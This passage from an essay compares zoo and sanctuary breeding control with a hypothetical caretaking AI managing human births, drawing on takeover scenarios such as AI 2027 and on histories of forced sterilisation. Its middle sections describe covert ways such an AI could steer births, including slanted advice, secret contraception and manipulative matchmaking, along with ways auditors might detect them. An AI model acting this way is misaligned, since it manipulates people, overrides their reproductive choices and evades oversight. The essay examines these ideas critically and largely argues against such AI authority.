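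This argument holds only if dependence must go badly, which Donaldson and Kymlicka deny in *Zoopolis* (2011). Everyone depends on others at some point, and people with severe disabilities may do so all their lives, but we do not conclude that such people should not exist. Donaldson and Kymlicka want domesticated animals to be citizens of a shared society, with a right not to have their reproduction restricted unnecessarily and a right to have their young cared for and protected by that society. These rights can be limited, but only for reasons beyond human convenience.

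Someone can accept citizenship for animals and still favour an end to breeding. A neglected child will usually learn to speak and can one day report the neglect, but a dog never can. To protect animal citizens properly, officials might have to watch their carers around the clock, which few people would tolerate. If society can't protect dependent animals well, it has a reason not to breed more of them. This position is more moderate than Francione's because it would change if protection improved. It also fits some animals better than others, since a pug needs much more from people than a hardy sheep on a large pasture.

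Francione and the sanctuaries can therefore follow the same rule today for different reasons. If farms stopped breeding animals and the last rescued animals had homes, a sanctuary that had relied on the argument from space could let its sheep have lambs, but Francione would still oppose breeding.

### Asking the animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka's deeper complaint is that sanctuary animals have no say in the kind of life they lead, even though they can often choose their food, friends and sleeping places. They compare sanctuaries to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "total institutions", places such as asylums and orphanages where staff organise every part of the residents' lives. The staff may be devoted, which makes it harder for them to notice when they violate someone's rights.

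Some people who run sanctuaries share the worry. Miriam Jones, who co-founded VINE Sanctuary in Vermont, lists "forced sterilization" among the impositions that people like her should find extremely problematic. She calls the small freedoms of sanctuary life "fake freedoms". Donaldson and Kymlicka disagree that these freedoms are fake, because they consider choosing one's friends a real freedom, if a limited one.

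VINE tries to include its animals by holding important discussions in a barn full of them. Its other co-founder, pattrice jones, says this keeps people from treating animals as abstractions. Donaldson and Kymlicka also propose that each sanctuary appoint someone to speak for the residents whenever staff appeal to safety or practicality. Both measures would make a careless ban on breeding less likely, but neither represents animals still waiting for a place at a sanctuary. At VINE, which focuses on rescuing dairy cows, a calf born there would take the place of a cow who is still on a dairy farm.

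The best way to find out what an animal wants is to give it a choice and see what it does. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe a private sanctuary near Kingston, Ontario, that kept one male and two female turkeys of a hardy old breed and took their eggs away. The turkeys could fly over the fences, and the females began to visit a wild flock. One of them nested outside the sanctuary, came back with a chick for a while, and then left for good with the chick and the other female. The male stayed and attached himself to two mallards.

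Donaldson and Kymlicka wonder whether she nested outside to keep her eggs. She may have, but turkeys nest in hidden places on the ground anyway, so she might have done the same if nobody had ever touched her eggs. Her departure is better evidence, because she knew both kinds of life and repeatedly chose between them, although she could not know how much more dangerous life in the wild was.

The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane thinks such choices matter less than Donaldson and Kymlicka believe. He says animals cannot form and revise a plan for their lives, so humans may decide for them as long as their basic interests are met. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that many people also find out how they want to live by trial and error rather than by reflection. If they are right, permanent sterilisation has a particular drawback, because it removes the chance to try breeding before the animal has shown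 what it wants. We can learn little from an animal's apparent contentment after neutering, since it may have lost the urge that would have made it discontented. This gives sanctuaries a reason to prefer separation or reversible contraception, even for animals that will never return to the wild, unless surgery is clearly better for the animal itself.

### Protecting individuals and ending a community

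The case for stopping all births is strongest for animals that mating or pregnancy would injure, such as thin-skinned turkeys. Their young would also inherit the same physical problems. Even Donaldson and Kymlicka accept the case for these animals.

The case for a breeding ban is still fairly strong for a group of healthy cows at a sanctuary that keeps taking in new animals. Each cow may miss raising a calf, but the group does not die out, because new residents of all ages join it. Most of the animals were strangers when they arrived, so the ban does not break up an existing community. The sanctuary could reduce the cows' loss by rescuing calves along with adults, or by allowing an occasional birth and rescuing a few fewer animals.

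In a closed group, where no animals join or are born, the members grow old together, and the last ones may live alone or have to move in with strangers. This falls on animals that are already alive, so it is a harm even if unborn animals have no claims. The retired research chimpanzees may come close to this situation. Chimp Haven has good reasons to prevent births, since any infant would face half a century in captivity, but those reasons do not remove the harm to the last residents. The sanctuary can reduce that harm by merging small groups while the animals are still young enough to adjust, and by taking in chimpanzees from private owners and other laboratories.

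Francione's proposal would put all domesticated animals in this position. Owners could bring the last cows, dogs and sheep together to give them good company into old age. But the proposal would end every such community, including any whose animals had mated and raised young when given the chance, showing that the community would have carried on.

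## Why a caretaking AI might manage human births, and how

Zoo coordinators, sanctuary staff and Francione all make decisions about births for animals that cannot discuss the matter. A few writers on artificial intelligence have imagined people in a similar position under a caretaking AI, a hypothetical system that aims to look after humans and has decisive power over how they live. These writers offer scenarios, arguments or forecasts, and only some of them mention births.

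### Scenarios of humans in an AI's care

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve scenarios for the time after machines surpass human intelligence. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests the AI might keep a minimal breeding population as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas.

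Such a population could be tiny. By the formula zoos use, a closed human population with 30-year generations needs an effective size of about 16 to keep 90% of its gene diversity for a century, though the actual number of people would have to be higher. A group that small would also need careful pairing, as zoo animals do.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, "descendants", the AI gives people lovable robot children and phases humanity out through a worldwide one-child policy. It treats people so well that they feel lucky. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a third scenario, the "benevolent dictator", in which an AI enforces strict rules and most people approve. The summary does not mention births.

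AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income by 2029, but their AI has no real concern for them. In 2030 it kills everyone to free up land for factories and solar panels. It stores human genomes and brain scans, and engineers human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in offices and approve of the AI's work.

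In this ending, the AI's expansion, not population growth, causes the shortage of space, and nobody manages human births. The number of places for humans would therefore depend on what else a powerful AI wanted the land for, just as the number of places for lions depends on what else a zoo wants to keep. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other versions of the story and say they are not particularly attached to this one.

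In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to Entrepreneur, he said a mother controlled by her baby is the only model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He also said he did not know how to build such an AI.

Hinton is concerned with whether AI will protect people, and his comparison to a mother and baby does not address how many people there should be. It does suggest one way a caretaking AI might differ from a zoo. A mother expects her baby to grow up and decide for itself whether to have children, while a zoo animal never gets to make that decision.

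In a comment published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, one expert describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction, including one in which people lose control without noticing and "gradually dwindle in number over the course of a generation". Preventing births could not cause extinction that quickly. If 8 billion people were spread evenly over the ages 0 to 80 and nobody had a child for 30 years, 5 billion would still be alive at the end.

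### Bostrom's argument about unchecked reproduction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a reason why someone might have to limit births even if most people want few children. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman had nine children, according to a source from 1985, and the community grew even though many members left. If such groups keep growing and pass on their way of life, they make up an ever larger share of humanity, and average fertility rises again. Bostrom concludes that if social and economic conditions stayed as they are, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated". The economist Thomas Malthus thought that population growth tends to outrun the food supply and keep most people poor.

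This would take a long time. A group of 100,000 people with four children per woman, all of whom survive and stay, would double every generation and pass 8 billion after 17 generations, or about 500 years. It would take longer if some of the children left.

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list on an internet forum, gives several ways the outcome could be different. In one, the economy grows without limit. In another, some ideas spread by drawing people's time and money away from having children. Genes that make people resist such ideas would then have an advantage, but the ideas might keep spreading anyway. Modern low birth rates fit this possibility, though they have lasted only a century or so, which is short compared with Bostrom's horizon.

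Bostrom thinks limits on births may have to be worldwide, since a country that limited births on its own would be outgrown by others. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argues that free competition could eliminate the kinds of beings and activities that people value. Under some conditions, he says, only a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution could prevent this. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he discusses population growth as a threat to lasting abundance. A caretaking AI with power everywhere could coordinate a global policy. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require the coordinator to be an AI, and human governments could also agree on limits if the problem arose.

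### What longer lives do to the number of births

A caretaking AI that cured diseases could create a population problem much sooner, because people who live longer take up places for longer, as zoo animals do when veterinary care improves. The formula for a full enclosure, N = B × L, also applies to people. With 100 million births a year and an average lifespan of 80 years, the population settles at 8 billion. If lifespan doubles and births stay the same, it settles at 16 billion.

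| Average lifespan | Population at 100 million births a year | Births a year that keep the population at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 8 billion | 100 million |
| 160 years | 16 billion | 50 million |
| 800 years | 80 billion | 10 million |
| 2,000 years | 200 billion | 4 million |

If people live longer, the number of births per year has to stay lower to keep the population from growing, but the number of children per woman does not. Two parents need about two children to replace them, whether they die at 80 or at 160. As long as lifespans are finite, families therefore need to be smaller only during the transition to longer lives.

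Suppose a treatment lets everyone live to 160. For simplicity, assume that women have their children at 30, half of all babies are girls and nobody dies early. If each woman has two children, there will still be 100 million births a year, but nobody will die for the next 80 years. The population will double to 16 billion and then stop growing.

Now suppose the women who are under 30 when the treatment arrives have one child each, and later generations go back to two. Births fall to 50 million a year and stay there. The population rises to 12 billion after 80 years. Then the older, larger generations begin to die, and after 160 years the population is back at 8 billion.

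A caretaker that never let the population exceed 8 billion would have to be much harsher. If nobody died for 80 years, it could allow no births in that time, and by the end every woman would be at least 80. Unless the treatment also extended fertility, people could not start having children again. Zoo coordinators who try to replace deaths exactly face a milder form of the same problem.

If nobody ever died, births would have to fall towards zero to keep the population within a limit, but nobody would have to be childless. In the example, 3 billion people are under 30 at the start. If every woman has one child, the next generation has 1.5 billion people, the one after that 750 million, and so on. Together, these generations add 3 billion people, so the population never exceeds 11 billion. With 1.5 children per woman, it approaches 17 billion. With two, it grows by 100 million a year forever.

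Even people who did not age would die in accidents. If their risk of death were one in 2,000 a year, they would live 2,000 years on average, and a population of 8 billion could have 4 million births a year without growing. These calculations also assume that women do not use their extra years to have more children. If a treatment kept women fertile until 120, some might start a second family at 90.

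A long-lived population would have few children even if its size never changed. About 19% of a stable population is under 15 when people live to 80, and about 9% when they live to 160. Japan today is close to that, with 11% of its people under 15 and 29% over 65, according to Population Reference Bureau figures in Baq.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*.

### Where human numbers stand now

Current trends point towards too few births for a stable population. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate ten years earlier. In the UN's main projection, the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to IISD, a Canadian policy institute, the same edition shows that women had 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A new edition was due in July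 2026, but the UN still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report in September.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the 2024 projections are too high. In their 2026 paper *Terra Incognita*, described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that world fertility is at most 2.19 children per woman. They put replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population level in the long run, at about 2.20 worldwide. The usual figure of 2.1 applies where child mortality is low. They acknowledge that the 0.01 gap between their two estimates is well within the measurement error. If recent trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

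The long-term decline in fertility is more certain than the date on which fertility fell below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a long-term decline in 219 of 236 countries and territories. In 2025, fertility was 1.51 births per woman in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. Fertility is at or below replacement in 121 countries and territories, which have over 70% of the world's people. Of these, 58 should still have larger populations in 2050 than now, because so many of their people are young.

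A caretaker that wanted a stable population might therefore press for more births, as zoo coordinators do when they recommend that a pair breed, but it would have little reason to hurry. If the whole world had Mexico's fertility rate, each generation would be about 72% of the size of the one before. Births would fall from 132.5 million in 2026, by Qazinform's figure, to about 5 million a year after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. That is still enough births for a population of almost 400 million if people live to 80, far more than the numbers at which zoo populations become fragile. And if Bostrom is right about high-fertility groups, the decline would reverse by itself.

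The effects of an ageing population would appear much sooner. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) warns that shrinking workforces will slow economic growth, strain public finances and increase the incentive to invest in AI-driven automation. But an AI able to look after humanity could presumably do most of the work, including caring for old people, so the economic case for more births would be weak. The remaining reason for more births would be that some people want children, grandchildren or younger company.

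A caretaker could also accept whatever number of births results from people's own choices. The United Nations Population Fund recommends something like this to governments. According to *UN agency* (2026), an article in the Philippine Star, the Fund's 2026 report advises them to adapt their policies on jobs, migration, care and old age to demographic change rather than focus narrowly on raising or lowering fertility. This advice suits a slowly changing population and would be harder to follow if a treatment suddenly doubled the human lifespan.

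### From advice to prohibition

A caretaker that wanted to change the number of births would have many methods, and could use most of them to raise or lower it. The mild ones may be hard to notice, because nobody has to announce them. People would usually know about the coercive ones but have more trouble refusing them.

**Advice.** The closest zoo practice to AI advice is the coordinator's yearly recommendation on which animals should breed. People who talk to an AI every day might ask it whether they can afford a second child or should wait five years, and its answers could lean one way. Even a slight bias could matter, because the difference between 2.2 and 2.1 children per woman is only one birth in 22. No single couple could tell that the AI's advice had tipped their decision.

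In AI 2027, an AI gains influence over officials by adjusting its advice in much this way, and few people notice. Researchers could detect a bias by asking the AI the same question on behalf of thousands of invented couples, then comparing its answers with those of independent advisers. Someone who suspects a bias can easily refuse the advice.

**Incentives.** Keepers can give or withhold the rain or long days that prompt some amphibians to breed. A caretaking AI could similarly pay people for each child, or for having none. Unlike amphibians, people can consider a published payment and decide whether it is worth it. Secret payments that varied from person to person would be harder to detect, so people would need to be able to compare what they received.

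A person can refuse a bonus if they can live without it. Refusing becomes difficult when the caretaker provides everyone's income, as with the basic income in AI 2027. Taking 30% of that income from parents with three children is then the same as paying a bonus to everyone else.

**Housing and medicine.** EAZA gives housing priority to animals that can help its breeding programmes. A caretaker could likewise offer larger homes to couples who have children, or keep families with a third child on the waiting list. It could also make life-extending treatment conditional on having no more children. Like zoos that breed and cull, a caretaker that withheld the treatment from parents would make room for births by shortening lives, though it would do so by letting people die sooner rather than by killing them.

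Each family would see only its own place in the queue. Someone outside the system would need figures on waiting times by family size to find a pattern. People could refuse only if another provider offered the same homes and medicines.

**Matchmaking.** Zoo programmes pair animals to preserve rare genes. Humans number in the billions and don't need this, but a caretaker AI that ran dating services could raise births by introducing people who both want children, or lower them by matching people who want children with people who don't. Neither partner would have reason to suspect this.

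An auditor could check whether the service matched people at least as well as a simple rule based on their stated wishes. People could refuse the service by meeting partners through friends, workplaces or clubs, as long as those did not also depend on the caretaker's introductions.

**Default contraception.** Most chimpanzees in European zoos are on contraception unless someone decides they should breed. A caretaker could give everyone an implant at puberty and remove it on request. Births might fall a lot even if every request were granted, because people who now become parents without planning to would have to ask first.

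Their freedom to refuse would depend on how quickly they could get the implant removed and whether their fertility then returned. Zoos found that lionesses could take years to become fertile again after deslorelin, so people would want the implant tested by researchers who did not answer to the caretaker.

Secret contraception, for example through food or medicine, would be hard to notice and hard to refuse. Independent laboratories could test blood samples for the drug. Birth statistics would be a weaker safeguard, because births are falling anyway and none of the explanations that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined is sufficient alone. They tentatively suggest that modern societies make large families more expensive and childlessness less of a disadvantage.

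The statistics can also be far off. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* compares a UN projection of about 1,046,000 births in Turkey in 2026 with the 895,374 registered there in 2025, a gap of about 14%. A gap of that size could hide a moderate programme of secret contraception until better records became available, though nobody has evidence of secret contraception anywhere.

**Prohibition.** EAZA members must follow a coordinator's recommendation not to breed an animal, and accredited sanctuaries may not intentionally breed their residents. A caretaker could similarly require a permit for each birth, and some governments have already limited births by force. People would know about the rule immediately. They could protest, hide a pregnancy or try to leave, but they would have nowhere to go if the caretaker governed everywhere.

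A prohibition also needs a penalty or a way to stop pregnancies. When its vasectomies failed, Chimp Haven cared for the infants and tightened its precautions. A caretaker could do the same for children born without a permit, though each such birth would breach the limit.

A caretaker seeking more births could also use coercion, by banning contraception or requiring women to bear children. GFAS opposes forcing animals to breed, for instance by artificial insemination. With artificial wombs and stored eggs and sperm, a caretaker could produce children without using force on anyone, and raise them itself. People could then no longer limit births by refusing to become parents. They could easily notice the new children, but to prevent such births they would need some say over the stored eggs and sperm.

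## Whether the animal precedent could justify controlling human reproduction

An AI with the means to limit human births would still need a justification, and zoos seem to supply one that many people already accept. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A keeper that knows more than its wards and has limited space may control their reproduction for the good of the group.
2. Humans would stand to a far more capable AI as zoo animals stand to their keepers.
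3. So such an AI may control human births.

Anyone who accepts breeding control in zoos but not under an AI has to reject one of the premises or narrow it.

Plato's *Republic* contains an early version of the argument, with human rulers in place of the AI. Socrates gets Glaucon to agree that he breeds his hunting dogs and cocks only from the best animals in their prime, then applies the principle to people. The rulers would pair the best men with the best women as often as possible, rigging a lottery so that inferior men blamed chance for the outcome. They would set the number of marriages to keep the city about the same size despite wars and diseases, much as a zoo coordinator plans births to match expected deaths. Officials would secretly dispose of infants born to inferior parents.

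One weakness in the comparison is that the rulers need the lottery to deceive the citizens, who would understand the breeding policy and object to it. Glaucon doesn't need to deceive his dogs, because they don't know he has a breeding policy.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, compare a superior AI to a shepherd, who cares for, protects and sometimes culls the flock. They propose testing whether an AI can manage weaker agents in this way and reason morally about it. They expect an AI that passes to see the danger in "domesticating" humans and avoid it. But their formula requires high scores for controlling and using the weaker agents and only a moderate score for care. It has no penalty for domestication, so an AI that managed human births could score well.

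### What a keeper's knowledge justifies

Knowing more than someone does not by itself give a right to decide for them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", according to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A doctor may predict better than her patient how a pregnancy will go, but the patient still decides whether to become pregnant. Zoo keepers can also argue that their animals cannot limit their own numbers. A giraffe cannot learn that the giraffe house is full or agree to wait, so giraffes would keep breeding if the keepers did nothing. The first premise is therefore most plausible for wards like these, though Regan would reject it even for them.

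The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a better defence of rule by experts. He thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Most people want their grandchildren to have enough room, and an AI might be better than parliaments at arranging that. But this defence requires that people can judge the authority's record. Rost doubts that they could judge a vastly superior AI, because it could shape the measures they would use. Birth limits would be especially hard to assess, because a couple told in 2040 to have only one child might not learn before 2100 whether the limit had been necessary, and nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

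Zoo staff also answer to people as capable as themselves, such as colleagues at other zoos and, in Germany, prosecutors. The animals play no part in these checks. Humans under an AI would need an outside party that could understand its decisions, and there may be none. Rost accepts that several AI systems checking one another could change his analysis, but people would then have to trust those systems.

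Keepers are also partly responsible for the shortage of space. Nuremberg's zoo, for example, chose to spend its money on other species instead of a larger baboon house. An AI that took land for its factories would create a shortage in the same way, and could then cite it as a reason to limit births. Some limit exists however people and the AI divide the land, and a population whose members never died could outgrow any space. Someone may therefore eventually have to limit births, but this doesn't show that the AI should be the one to do it, or support a limit that the AI has lowered for its own purposes.

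The keeper also decides what counts as a viable population. Biologists can calculate how many animals a genetic goal requires, but zoos choose the goal, and they have changed it over the years. An effective population size of 500 would keep about 97% of human gene diversity for a thousand years, so an AI concerned only with genetic viability could reduce humanity to a few thousand people and still meet its goal.

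A wiser AI would use a richer standard, such as how well people's lives go. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to promote human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, listing individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. The answer would determine how much a birth limit harms people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI that takes control for people's own good. People may lose nothing if welfare is only pleasure, but losing control is itself a loss if welfare includes being able to choose how to live. An AI that measured only contentment could therefore take away people's choice about children and record no harm, just as a healthy animal's painless death counts as no harm under EAZA's statement.

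### When governments controlled births

Human authorities have claimed to know better than their subjects who should have children and how many. Their record is the most direct evidence of what happens when a keeper controls human births.

#### The United States

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, according to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*. The law was a product of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The early laws had legal flaws, so Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office drafted a model statute, which Virginia followed closely in its 1924 law.

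In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's plan to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom a state institution had classed as feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a state could ask its best citizens to die in war, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who drained its strength. He also compared the operation to compulsory vaccination. Historians later found that Buck had become pregnant through rape and that her daughter did well at school.

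*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* reports that US states forcibly sterilised almost 70,000 people in the early 20th century, and that *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court ruling that upheld forced sterilisation, has never been overturned. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports 18,552 sterilisations of people classed as insane between 1907 and 1940, half of them in California. Institutions there also kept men and women apart, a method that zoos and sanctuaries use to stop animals breeding.

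The officials decided who was unfit, and they used broad categories. *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of California's programme, explains that "feeblemindedness" covered people who seemed unable to do productive work or to behave as others expected. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told her religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. She was sent to the state hospital, where staff diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her.

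These ideas outlasted the laws. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* reports that at least 144 women in California's prisons had their tubes tied without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. A prison doctor told a reporter that the $147,460 the operations cost was little compared with the welfare payments saved.

#### India, 1975 to 1977

Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. Her government set sterilisation targets for the states, which passed quotas down to local officials. Some teachers lost pay if they did not bring in enough people, and some authorities required the operation for housing or licences. In the financial year 1976–77, doctors sterilised about 8.1 million people, almost twice the target of about 4.3 million. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later counted 1,774 deaths linked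 to the operations.

Voters removed Gandhi's party from power in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below one million the following year. The campaign had damaged public trust in family planning. India's fertility rate still fell to about two children per woman by 2021, mostly without open compulsion.

#### China, 1980 to 2015

China limited most urban couples to one child, and many rural couples to two if the first was a girl. Officials issued birth permits, fined families and often forced women to have abortions, sterilisations or intrauterine devices. In 1983 alone, doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions.

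China's government says its one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Many demographers think the number is far lower, because fertility had already fallen from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 by the end of the decade, and it also fell steeply in neighbouring countries without such a policy. The 1970s decline is an imperfect comparison, since China's campaign in that decade also put couples under pressure.

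In China, many families wanted a son and aborted female foetuses, so by 2010 about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. The government allowed two children per couple from 2016 and three from 2021, but fertility has since dropped to about one child per woman. North American zoo lions also bred poorly after their breeding ban ended, though the likely cause in China is the cost of raising children.

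#### Peru, 1996 to 2000

Peru's family planning programme under President Alberto Fujimori sterilised an estimated 314,605 women and 24,563 men, according to *What Happens When Transitional Justice Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind?* (Santana Sánchez, 2026). The programme was officially voluntary, but reports documented quotas, bonuses for medical staff and welfare benefits that depended on the operation. It mainly targeted poor and Indigenous women in rural areas. Not all of these sterilisations were forced, and nobody knows exactly how many were.

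In 1997, health workers repeatedly visited the home of Celia Ramos Durand, a 34-year-old mother of three, to press her to have her tubes tied. She died 19 days after the operation. In March 2026, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Peru responsible. It classed forced sterilisation as a gross human rights violation, so a time limit cannot block an investigation.

#### What an AI might do better

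Defenders of a caretaking AI can argue that these governments failed because they were human. They believed bad science, despised the poor and ran dirty clinics. An AI might avoid all of this, and it could count births far more accurately than Indian or Chinese officials did. That would remove some of the harm, especially the botched operations and the invented hereditary defects.

Other harms had little to do with ignorance. India's officials exceeded their targets because the quotas were based on the number of operations, not on consent. In China, families responded to the limit by aborting girls. A well-informed planner could have foreseen this but could have prevented it only by watching pregnancies more closely. In each country, the burden fell mostly on those least able to refuse, a group that could include everyone under a caretaking AI. An AI's competence would make its programme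 less bloody but might also make it harder to stop, whereas Indian voters could end theirs by changing the government.

#### Selecting people by their genes

Zoo coordinators who choose parents by mean kinship do not think that animals with rare genes are better, whereas eugenicists wanted fewer people they considered inferior. But both let ancestry decide which individuals may reproduce. If an AI applied mean kinship to people, a woman with many siblings and cousins would be among the last to receive permission to have children, and members of a small, isolated group would be under pressure to have them.

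Couples already use genetic tests to avoid passing on serious diseases, but this does little to justify an AI controlling human reproduction. The couples choose the tests and decide what to do with the results, whereas the AI would make those decisions for them. It would also have no conservation reason to select parents unless only a tiny population survived, and even then people could ask the AI for advice on whom to marry and ignore it if they wished.

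### Whether people would be like zoo animals to an AI

People can understand that space is short and choose to have fewer children. Fertility has already fallen below replacement in much of the world, mostly without laws that limit births.

Bostrom's argument about the Hutterites is a serious answer, because many separate, reasonable choices might still add up to a disaster. But people can deal with such problems by agreeing on a common rule, and they could ask an AI to predict its effects and even enforce it, which giraffes cannot ask of their keepers.

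#### An AI that judged human capacities

A more troubling reply is that an AI could judge human capacities as humans judge those of animals. Keepers think baboons understand their situation too poorly to decide how large their group should be. An AI that could model the world centuries ahead might think the same of a human parliament. If a gap in ability justifies keepers in deciding for baboons, a similar gap would seem to justify the AI in deciding for humans.

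Nozick's *Constraints and Animals* (1974) describes a view it calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal if the total benefit is greater than its loss. A superior AI could draw the same distinction between itself and people, and treat people as people treat animals. Nozick thought the view gave animals too little protection.

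Philosophers disagree about whether any moral status is higher than that of persons. Allen Buchanan thinks none is. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues against him that beings with a higher status are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thinks Buchanan's case fails, though he proposes a different reply to the worry about creating such beings. They were discussing people with enhanced minds, but the same question arises for AI.

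The answer depends on what gives a being moral status. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel observes that if status comes from the capacity for pleasure, a machine that felt vastly more pleasure than any human might deserve much greater weight. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats personhood as a threshold that humans already meet because they have the two "moral powers", John Rawls's term for a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. If moral status works this way, a brilliant AI would be at most humans' equal, a possibility that *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) also raises.

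The argument from zoos can fail even if the AI has a higher status than humans. Higher status would give the AI's interests more weight when they conflicted with human interests. But a caretaker claims to act for the sake of humans, and whether it may overrule them for their own good depends on whether they can make the decision themselves. The arrival of a more intelligent being does not reduce that ability, so a woman who could weigh up having a child in a crowded world before the AI appeared can do so just as well afterwards.

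The AI could fairly object that humans have conveniently set the threshold for having a say on birth limits just below themselves. But the threshold can be defined without naming a species, as the ability to understand the shortage, help make a rule, follow it and complain about it. Most human adults can do all four, and as far as anyone knows, no zoo animal can. An AI that wanted to set a higher threshold would have to show why the decision requires more.

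The AI might claim that a good rule requires predictions no human can make. People often handle this difficulty by leaving the predictions to experts and keeping the decision for themselves. Legislators, for example, set limits on what a central bank may do, question its staff and choose its leaders. Rost warns that this works only while the legislators can still tell whether the experts are doing well. The case against the AI is weakest here, because if humans could no longer understand even the outcomes, they might have to choose between trusting the AI's word and rejecting advice they needed.

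Young children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot do the four things on the list, but that does not make them like zoo animals. Parents and guardians may decide for them, but only for the benefit of the child or disabled person. A guardian who had a disabled woman sterilised to free a place in an institution would be doing what the American states did.

#### Other comparisons

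Some critics reject the animal comparison because animals did not create humans, whereas humans would have created the AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a writer who thinks that an AI would regard people as its parents and that people do not usually kill their parents. A commenter on the forum post *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* points out the same difference.

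Comparing an AI to a grown child who cares for its parents is weak as a prediction, because an AI will be grateful to its makers only if its training has given it something like gratitude. The comparison has more force as a moral point, because adults who look after their ageing parents don't acquire a right to run their parents' lives. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists several partial analogies for how a superintelligent AI might relate to humans, including parents and children, people and aliens, and ordinary and biologically enhanced humans. If an AI is more like an enhanced human, it has no more authority over other people's families than a gifted neighbour does. The argument from zoos needs a reason to prefer the comparison with zoo animals, the only one in which humans have no say.

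### Whether the argument counts against zoos

If the conclusion about humans is unacceptable, what zoos do to animals may also be wrong. Nozick remarks that showing that two views conflict doesn't establish which to give up. Regan and Francione would reject the keeper's right to control either animals or humans.

Someone can reject the AI's control because people can decide for themselves, yet accept that a zoo may have to decide for giraffes, which can't. This argument supports preventing births better than it supports the zoo's other practices. Zoos are still responsible for the shortages they create and the targets they set, whatever the species.

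The defence of culling is weakened most, because the claim that a painless death doesn't harm the victim would also excuse an AI that killed people in their sleep. Like Salt, Nozick imagines parents who plan to kill their child after a few good years, though Nozick's parents do so because they have already reached a fixed limit on children. He answers that existing people have claims even against those who created them, and that animals may have such claims too, though weaker ones. So anyone who supports breed and cull for giraffes but opposes it for humans has to argue that giraffes have weaker claims to their lives, and can't rely on the idea that death is neutral.

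### What international law forbids

Several international agreements protect people from control over their reproduction. All of them were written for governments and people, and none mentions AI.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 binds more than 150 states. Under Article II(d), imposing "measures intended to prevent births" within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy that group, in whole or in part. A worldwide limit meant to keep the population steady would therefore not be genocide, though a limit aimed at one people could be. An AI that phased out all of humanity would destroy every protected group, but a lawyer could argue that it did not target any of them as such. The Convention requires states to punish rulers, officials and private individuals who commit genocide, so it could apply to people who built or directed an AI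 for this purpose, but it provides no means of punishing the AI.

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, adopted by the UN in 1979, binds 189 states. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Under Article 16, states must ensure that women have the same rights as men to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. Because the article requires equality, an AI that restricted men and women alike might claim to comply with its wording. The treaty also requires states to act against discrimination by any person, organisation or enterprise, so they would have to regulate a company whose AI restricted women's choices. Ratification alone does not prevent abuse, since China joined in 1980 and Peru in 1982, before the worst abuses in their population control programmes.

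The programme that 179 states adopted at the 1994 population conference in Cairo recognises the right of all couples and individuals to decide on the number, spacing and timing of their children without discrimination, coercion or violence. It also says that governments should not impose targets or quotas on family planning providers. The programme is not legally binding, and Peru was using quotas two years later.

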